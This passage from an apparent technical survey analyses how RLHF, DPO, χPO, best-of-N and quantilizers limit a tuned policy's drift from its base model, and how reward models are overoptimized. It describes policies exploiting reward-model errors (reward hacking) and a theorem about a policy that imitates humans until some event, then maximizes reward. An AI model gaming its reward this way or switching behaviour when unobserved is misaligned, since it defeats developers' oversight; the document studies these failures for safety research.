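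Pretraining may partly make up for this. A reward model usually starts from a network trained on a lot of text about poisons, fraud and unsafe code, and it may represent a new hazard as a mixture of old ones that labelers did penalize. The new contrast would then lie close to the span of the labeled ones, and the votes would be relevant to it. This is plausible for hazards that people have written about, but less so for a harm that nobody has described. The language results show that pretraining can supply shared features of this kind. In either case, the old comparisons don't show whether the network represents the new hazard this way, and finding out takes at least a few judgments of responses with the new feature.

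## Limiting the policy: KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and pessimism

A developer who can't tell whether the reward model has learned the right features can still limit how far the tuned policy moves from familiar responses. The simplest limit is a cap $B$ on the density ratio, so that $\pi(y \mid x) \le B\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every prompt and response. Let $h(x,y) \ge 0$ be any measure of harm, for example 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for any other. No response can then contribute more than $B$ times as much expected harm as before, so

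$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; B\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h].$$

With a cap of $B = 16$, if the base model gives dangerous answers to one prompt in a million, the tuned policy gives them to at most 16 in a million, even if the reward model is badly wrong. When the base model wrote the labeled responses, the cap also keeps the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ at or below $B$, which limits how much of the reward model's error carries over to the tuned policy. The cap applies to good behavior too, so an excellent response that the base model gives once in a million answers can't become more common than 16 in a million.

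Standard RLHF has no such cap. It penalizes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and logarithms grow slowly.

### How little a KL limit rules out

Suppose a policy copies the base model except that it moves 1 percent of its probability to a single response that the base model gives once in a billion answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is about

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln 0.99 \;\approx\; 0.161 - 0.010 \;=\; 0.151$$

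nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The density ratio for that response is ten million. If the response were another thousand times rarer, the ratio would be ten billion and the KL divergence only 0.22.

More generally, Song and colleagues calculate that if a policy gives a response with probability $\alpha$, a KL limit of $\varepsilon$ allows a density ratio on the order of $e^{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. A limit of one nat therefore allows a ratio of around $10^{43}$ for a response that the policy gives 1 percent of the time. A KL limit only weakly restricts how often a rare response can appear. Under a limit of 9.7 nats, a policy can still give the one-in-a-billion response half the time, and tuned models often move much further. In Song and colleagues' experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO moved a 1.4-billion-parameter model about 45 nats from its base model and a 2.8-billion-parameter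 model 69 nats.

How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about average reward or safety. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a change to 1 percent of answers can lower the average reward by at most 0.01. But if that response is dangerous, its risk has grown ten-million-fold, and any safety certificate would have to account for the increase.

The table below compares three policies, including the running example and the earlier one with 500 harmless wording choices.

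| Change from the base model | KL | $C(\pi)$ | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers go to a one-in-a-billion response | 0.15 | 100,000 | $10^7$ |
| 77% of answers go to a one-in-a-million response | 10 | 586,000 | 766,000 |
| 500 wording choices go 60/40 instead of 50/50 | 10 | $3.3 \times 10^8$ | $4 \times 10^{39}$ |

The last two policies are equally far from the base model in KL, though one relies mostly on a response that labelers probably never saw and the other changes only its style. The coverage coefficient is stricter, but it makes the change of style look more than 500 times worse. All three measures treat responses as strings, so a limit strict enough to stop the first two policies may also stop many harmless changes.

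### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF because it doesn't measure the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues show what can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible responses, but the base model, which also generates the labeled pairs, produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$. A policy could keep this ratio and move 99 percent of its probability to $y_3$ without changing the loss, no matter how many comparisons there were.

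Their proof covers a case more favorable to DPO, in which the rewards implied by the policy must be close to the true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, not just have the right gap. Small errors can still let probability move to $y_3$. If both implied rewards are 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5 percent, of the policy's probability is left over and can go to $y_3$. Song and colleagues' measure of success subtracts the KL penalty from the true reward, and here it equals minus infinity because the KL divergence is infinite. Good performance on the labeled responses therefore doesn't guarantee good performance overall, although the true reward needn't collapse, since $y_3$ may happen to be good. Neural networks rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the DPO loss also doesn't penalize moving probability to a possible response that happens to be missing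 from the data.

RLHF avoids this failure if the learned reward is bounded. Suppose $\hat r$ always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The ideal tuned policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the base model, which pays no penalty. Its average learned reward can exceed the base model's by at most $2R'$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues then prove that RLHF's shortfall is at most proportional to the product of the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data and the largest density ratio of any policy within that KL limit. DPO's bound has the same form but uses the largest ratio over all policies. If $\hat r$ is unbounded, RLHF fails in the same example, because a large enough score for $y_3$ outweighs any finite penalty for a very rare response. Song and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that $\hat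 r$ is bounded because developers commonly clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no natural equivalent, since its implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has no upper limit.

This is an advantage for RLHF, but the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit can always give a response that the base model gives twice in a billion answers, so the multiplier is at least 480 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF can't achieve a useful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism.

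They also propose HyPO, a fix for DPO that adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. In the summarization experiments, HyPO reduced the smaller model's KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2 to 46.4 percent. For the larger model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model they both started from scored 8.10.

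Changing the shape of the loss doesn't remove the need for coverage. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyzes a family of offline methods and bounds the shortfall in terms of the loss function's curvature and the data's coverage. In its summarization test, IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, as the theory predicted. Yet Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage as well. A better loss helps a method learn from the labeled responses, but it doesn't control where the remaining probability goes.

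### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Pessimism accounts directly for uncertainty in the reward model. Zhu and colleagues do this for rewards that are a weighted sum of $k$ known features. Their algorithm first fits the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, then forms a confidence set of all weight vectors close enough to $\hat\theta$ to be plausible given the data. It scores each policy using the weights in that set that give the policy its lowest value, and picks the policy with the highest score.

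Let $v_\pi$ be the average feature contrast between the policy's responses and some fixed reference point, such as a common response. If the matrix of labeled contrasts $\Sigma_D$ has an inverse, the worst-case value is

$$\hat J_{\text{low}}(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top v_\pi - f\,\|v_\pi\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}, \qquad f = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term is the usual estimate. The second is the error bound from the previous section, so the algorithm marks a policy down if its responses differ from the reference in directions that labelers seldom compared. (If $\Sigma_D$ has no inverse, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix.)

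With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights are in the confidence set, and the worst-case value then never exceeds the true value. This removes the term that made all-policy coverage necessary, the overestimate for whichever policy the search happens to find. What remains is the underestimate for the policy one hopes to match:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2f\,\|v_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$$

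Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with comparable coverage.

The four-response problem mentioned earlier shows why plain maximum likelihood fails. If we leave out a third feature that all four responses lack, the true weights are $(-1, 0.1)$, and the features and true rewards are as follows.

| Response | Features | True reward |
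|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $(1,1)$ | $-0.9$ |
| $y_2$ | $(1,0)$ | $-1.0$ |
| $y_3$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |
| $y_4$ | $(0,1)$ | $0.1$ |

Labelers compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and $y_2$ with $y_3$ in the remaining one. Although $y_2$ is much worse than $y_3$, it has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If $y_2$ wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and the policy chooses $y_1$ or $y_2$, losing at least 1.0 compared with the best response. For large $n$, the average loss is about 0.27, and it does not shrink as $n$ grows because the other comparisons contain no information about the first feature.

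Pessimism avoids $y_1$ and $y_2$ because only one vote connects them to $y_3$. With enough data it chooses $y_4$, which no labeler has seen. The contrast between $y_4$ and $y_3$ is $(0,1)$, the same as between $y_1$ and $y_2$, which labelers compared $n-1$ times. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.02, small enough to detect an advantage of 0.1. So pessimism doesn't necessarily keep a policy near the labeled responses. It can adopt a new response that old votes support if the features are right, but the penalty doesn't account for a hazard that the features omit, as in the earlier example.

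For a neural network, the algorithm is hard to use as written. Zhu and colleagues extend the estimation result to nonlinear rewards, but the error bound then contains a term that doesn't vanish as data accumulate. They suggest that the regularization in InstructGPT, which kept the policy near the original model, serves as a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues disagree, because uncertainty can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

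### Penalizing the coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the coverage coefficient, measured relative to the base model. This is in effect a chi-squared penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, C(\pi)$$

This works because the learned reward can overestimate a policy by roughly $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$, as before, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error in reward gaps on the data. For any value of $C$,

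$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} - \beta C \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

so the penalty cancels all but a small part of the possible overestimate, whichever policy the search finds. A larger $\beta$ reduces what is left over, but it also penalizes the good policy $\pi^*$ by $\beta\, C(\pi^*)$. The right choice balances the two.

The resulting algorithm, $\chi$PO, is almost identical to DPO. DPO applies a logarithm to each density ratio, while $\chi$PO applies the link function $\psi(z) = z + \log z$:

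$$\max_\pi \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

It also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the algebra that lets DPO skip the reward model fails.

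For large ratios, $\psi(z)$ is close to $z$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ideal $\chi$PO policy's density ratio is therefore at most on the order of $1 + R/\beta$, whereas a KL penalty allows a ratio of $e^{R/\beta}$. In the running example, the KL-penalized policy gives the one-in-a-million response 77 percent of the time, while the ideal $\chi$PO policy with the same $\beta$ gives it about 13 times in a million.

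Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, $\chi$PO satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm chooses from. Only the coverage of the target policy $\pi^*$ appears. The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the base model and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The set of policies must include the one that would be ideal under the true reward and the mixed penalty (realizability). And the reward gaps implied by any policy in the set must stay below $V_{\max}$, which a developer can check and enforce.

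The theorem is more useful for showing how error shrinks than for calculating actual error bounds. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which nobody knows in advance. With a fixed $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the guarantee still holds for every target policy at once, but the bound grows with $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

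Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
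| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is a standard setup for DPO, the difference is within the noise. The advantage of $\chi$PO appears with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO collapses. This is good evidence that $\chi$PO is more robust, at least for a small model writing short texts, but it doesn't show that either method learned anything about responses missing from the data.

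### Four responses and a thousand comparisons

Huang and colleagues give an example that shows both the benefit and the drawback. The base model chooses among four responses to a single prompt. With $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons, two of them each have probability $1/(2n) = 0.0005$. The learner is given that one of these two has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but not which is which.

There is a 13.5 percent chance that neither rare response appears in 2,000 draws from the base model. Both hypotheses then fit the labels equally well, so the learner must choose between them arbitrarily. If it chooses wrongly, the ideal policies under the mistaken reward are those in the last two columns below, which use $\beta = 1/(2\ln n) \approx 0.072$ for DPO and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n \approx 0.032$ for $\chi$PO.

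| Response | Base model | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.98% | 99.2% |
| $y_1$ | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| $y_2$ | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 49.98% | 0.8% |
| $y_3$ | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.05% | under 0.001% |

The DPO column follows from the closed form. The exponential multiplies the weight of $y_0$ by $n$ and that of $y_2$ by $n^2$, so both reach a weight of 500. DPO therefore gives half its probability to $y_2$, a worthless response that no labeler saw. Under the mistaken reward, the policy's value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, but its true value is still 0.25. The $\chi$PO policy gives $y_2$ less than 1 percent, which is within Huang and colleagues' limit of $1/(\beta n)$, or about 3.2 percent. Its true value is 0.496.

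Raising $\beta$ to about 0.145 would help DPO here. It would then give $y_0$ 94 percent of the time and reach a respectable value of 0.47. But DPO can improve more slowly with data than $\chi$PO. In a slightly larger version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that for every choice of $\beta$, there is a case where DPO's shortfall is at least of order $1/\ln n$, while $\chi$PO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Several groups have proposed adding a term that rewards DPO for imitating the base model's responses, but this doesn't change the result, because both hypotheses score equally well on that term.

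Here too, DPO makes the labeled responses $y_0$ and $y_3$ both rarer than they were in the base model.

The drawback of pessimism is that the policy still rarely produces $y_1$, the best response. If the tie had broken in favor of $y_1$, DPO would have produced it half the time and reached a value of 0.75, while $\chi$PO would have produced it 0.8 percent of the time and reached only 0.504. If a coin flip breaks the tie, both methods average 0.50. In this example, pessimism replaces a gamble between 0.25 and 0.75 with a nearly certain 0.5, without improving the average. A developer using it still can't tell which of the two rare responses is worth having.

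### When preferences have no single scale

Guarantees that depend only on covering the target policy also rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can run in cycles, there may be no best response. A common substitute for it is the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two preference models with the same base model, where the density ratio of a minimax winner is at most 2. Even if an algorithm can use the fact that one of the two models is correct, and however many comparisons it has, some opponent will beat its output at least 53 percent of the time on average in at least one of the two cases.

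When preferences don't follow a single reward scale, the data must cover a good response and also show how it fares against its strongest opponents, which may be poorly covered. A single scale would remove this second requirement, because comparing a new response with one familiar response would place it relative to all the others. Huang and colleagues recover a guarantee with an iterative version of $\chi$PO, provided that the data cover a nearly best reply to every policy.

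### Choosing among the base model's own responses

A developer can also leave the base model unchanged and select from its responses. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the usual method, best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can return $y$ only if at least one draw is $y$, which has probability at most $N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Best-of-N therefore caps the density ratio at $B = N$, even if the reward model is wrong.

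A quantilizer, which Taylor studied in 2016, ranks the base model's responses by learned reward and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. This multiplies the probability of every response in that fraction by $1/q$ and removes the others, so expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base model's. With $q = 0.01$, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. No other policy that caps each response's probability at $1/q$ times the base model's has a higher average learned reward, because the quantilizer gives the top-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows.

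Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 16$, or 2.8 nats. A policy whose only limit is a KL divergence of 2.8 nats could give the one-in-a-billion response more than a tenth of the time.

These caps apply to a single choice. If an agent uses best-of-16 at each of five turns, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach $16^5$, about a million. Selecting among 16 complete sequences would keep the cap at 16, but the developer would have to run all 16 first, which isn't possible with a real user or an action that can't be undone.

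The sampling requirement shows how little such methods can do for very rare behavior. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the base model gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. Then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

draws are enough for at least one to be good with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, 30 draws give a 95 percent chance. If it is one in a million, it takes three million draws per prompt, and the cap on harm is then three million as well.

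Earlier theory of such methods mostly assumed a reward model of known accuracy. Hanneke and colleagues ask when labels alone are enough to learn how to select. In their setting, each response is either good or bad, and labelers mark the good ones in batches drawn from the base model. The method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates. Whether this can succeed depends on the class of possible reward functions. The class can separate a list of response pairs if, for every way of picking one response from each pair, it contains a function that rates the picked responses good and the others bad. If the class can separate arbitrarily long lists, no finite dataset is enough in general. Otherwise, some finite number of labels is enough.

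No coverage coefficient appears in this result because the candidates come from the same base model as the labeled responses, so the learner never evaluates responses from an unfamiliar distribution. For the same reason, the result does not support a behavior that the base model almost never produces.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Bounded rewards mattered for Song and colleagues' guarantee. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty can fail badly without them. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If $U$ has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

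Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, and a policy moves one answer in 100,000 to responses whose error is above a million, which the base model gives once in a trillion. The average learned reward rises by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Moving one answer in ten million to responses with an error above 100 million gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.000002 nats. The policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, and if utility itself has a light tail, it is no better. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the chosen responses were.

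The chi-squared penalty doesn't vanish in this way, because both policies in the example have a coverage coefficient of about 101. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the increase in average error to $\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$ times the error's standard deviation, so a small chi-squared divergence protects against the problem whenever that standard deviation is finite. Clipping the learned reward also prevents the problem.

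Kwa and colleagues prove that the result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. The ideal policy's true utility then grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. They add that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors related to length, which also affects quality.

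Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have been 13.35 nats from the base model and gained only about 0.02 in average reward. These models are small and old, and it is hard to rule out a heavy tail too rare to show up in samples. Kwa and colleagues prove that the bad policies exist, but training may not find them, and they say the outcome depends on how the optimization proceeds.

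Choosing only very high-scoring responses has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, the average utility of responses above a score threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This applies directly to a quantilizer, which loses its benefit as $q$ becomes very small, while its limit on harm, $1/q$, loosens.

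### Staying near a learned imitator

All of these limits rely on the base model being safe to stay close to. But the base model is a learned imitation of human writing, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator is a much weaker guarantee than staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time because its training data was insufficient to rule it out. Imitation training minimizes the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which is only about 0.01 nats here, so the fit is excellent by that measure. A tuned policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the person. Density-ratio caps have the same limitation. For example, best-of-16 sampling limits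 the rate of a harmful action to 16 times the imitator's rate, regardless of the person's rate.

Cohen and colleagues develop this into a theorem about an idealized imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such explanation is "act as the humans did until event $E$ happens, then maximize reward." If $E$ has never happened, it fits the data as well as "always act as the humans did." The imitator must therefore give it some weight, so the KL divergence from the imitator to a policy that starts maximizing reward after $E$ is no larger than the extra program length. If the additional code took 1,000 bits, the divergence would be at most 693 nats over the agent's lifetime, or 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens.

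Giving the imitator more data affects the bound only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so collecting more demonstrations makes a given KL limit safer only extremely slowly.

The theorem doesn't establish that real models behave this way. The ideal imitator can't be computed, the theorem only shows that a policy with low KL exists, and near-maximal reward is dangerous only if the reward is wrong in the relevant way. Cohen and colleagues found related behavior, though, when they tuned a language model with Mixtral 8x7B as its base. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviors in new situations, and the tuned policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

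Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator that asks a person for help whenever plausible explanations of the demonstrations imply different actions. In theory, a policy that stays close to such an imitator avoids the problem, but the method is currently intractable and they couldn't test it. It would also no longer be purely offline, since each request for help produces a new human judgment in a situation the old data didn't settle.

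## How reward models err on responses unlike their training data

Limits on the tuned policy would matter much less if reward models stayed accurate as tuning changed the policy. They often do for a while, but then overoptimization begins. How soon it begins depends on the kind of error the reward model makes, and accuracy on the original comparisons usually doesn't predict it.

### Measuring the fall with a simulated judge

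Tracking true quality throughout many tuning runs would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3 policy against one of the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

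They did this with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Both times the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, whose average reward they set to zero, two simple curves fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \ln d)$$

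The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using $N$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and the curve correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

Under these formulas, optimizing too far eventually erases the whole gain in gold reward. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

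Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave much better results, but going through the same ones four times instead of once made no difference. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from tuning than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both.

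Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. They also found that adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

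A simulated judge can't reveal errors it shares with the reward models trained on its labels. If the gold reward model and the small ones both overrate long answers, the gold reward will rise as answers get longer, even if people would like them less. The gold labels also had no noise, unlike human ones, and the setup doesn't include labelers who choose a response that only looks right. Gao and colleagues add that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the gold reward rises and then falls than that any particular distance from the initial policy is safe.

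### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow much the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven KL weights for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit this curve well. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

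Another measure of a tuned policy is how often its implied reward orders held-out pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would have had little reason to expect the best summaries from it.

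Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss, as described earlier, does not constrain unlabeled responses. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial problem with a single labeled preference, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Too few labels

When the training data contains few responses of a given kind, the labels may not determine the reward for such responses, so the reward model's scores on them depend partly on chance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by pretraining the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing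 summaries faithful to the source. For the last task, they used labels of factual consistency instead of preferences.

The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared had similar accuracies on held-out data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for the assistant. After a policy was tuned on one of the reward models, the reward models agreed even less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

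This kind of error varies between reward models, and more labels in the right region reduce it. That makes it the easiest kind to address, at least if the developer knows which region to label.

### A cue that stops tracking quality

When two cues always go together, a reward model may learn the wrong one, and more labels from the same source can't help it tell them apart. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how bad the result can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labeled using a known true reward. Then they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

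| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict the labels from the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference keeps improving as the spoon moves farther away, so the robot learned to move the spoon toward the head and even past it.

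The failure came from the learned reward, not from poor optimization. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward averaged 277 on it, while the robot that actually fed people averaged 124. Their true rewards were $-27$ and 129, respectively. The reward model's input also contained all the relevant information. In the reaching task, results improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles, which left the reward model fewer wrong cues to learn. Across their experiments, validation accuracy was a poor guide to the robot's performance, and some reward models with over 99 percent test accuracy still produced bad policies.

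Length is the familiar example in text. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of DPO's implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still fell, so length can't have been the only cue at fault. The experiment described earlier, with correlated truthfulness and instruction-following scores, is a milder case because its data included some examples in which the two scores diverged.

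### How optimization selects for error

Even a reward model whose errors average zero will overrate the responses it selects. Suppose the true quality of the base model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model would rank 75 percent of random pairs correctly, slightly more than InstructGPT's reward models did.

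Now draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. That score averages 2.50. For normal distributions with mean zero, Gao and colleagues give the expected true quality behind a given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the selected response has an average true quality of 1.25 and an average error of $+1.25$. The reward model therefore has a large bias on the responses that reach the user, even though it has none across the base model's responses.

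The true quality of 1.25 is still an improvement, and drawing more responses would raise it further, so this isn't yet overoptimization. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that if independent noise of this sort had been the only error in their own experiments, the gold reward could never have fallen. They blame the fall mainly on failures outside the training distribution.

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes its true quality $-2$, but the reward model scores it 8. Best-of-N will then return a flawed response whenever it draws one, so the true quality of its output can fall.

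| Responses drawn | Learned reward | True quality | True quality if there were no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.58 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 6.74 | −0.42 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.00 | −2.00 | 2.72 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises at first, but at 1,000 draws it is worse than if the developer had ignored the reward model. A test on random pairs would hardly notice the flaw, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two flawed responses. (The heavy-tailed errors in the previous section can do similar damage without any distinct flaw.)

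Eisenstein and colleagues saw this selection with real reward models. When they used one reward model to pick the best of several responses, it scored the chosen response higher than other reward models did. Reward models pretrained with a different seed scored that response significantly lower, and the gap also appeared with larger models.

### Why low error on the data isn't enough

The coverage bound from earlier limits how far error on the data can mislead a policy, but it leaves open whether a cleverer algorithm could do better with the same reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that none can by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. For any algorithm and any coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that the problem allows, there is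 a true reward, a reward model with that error and a target policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ such that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

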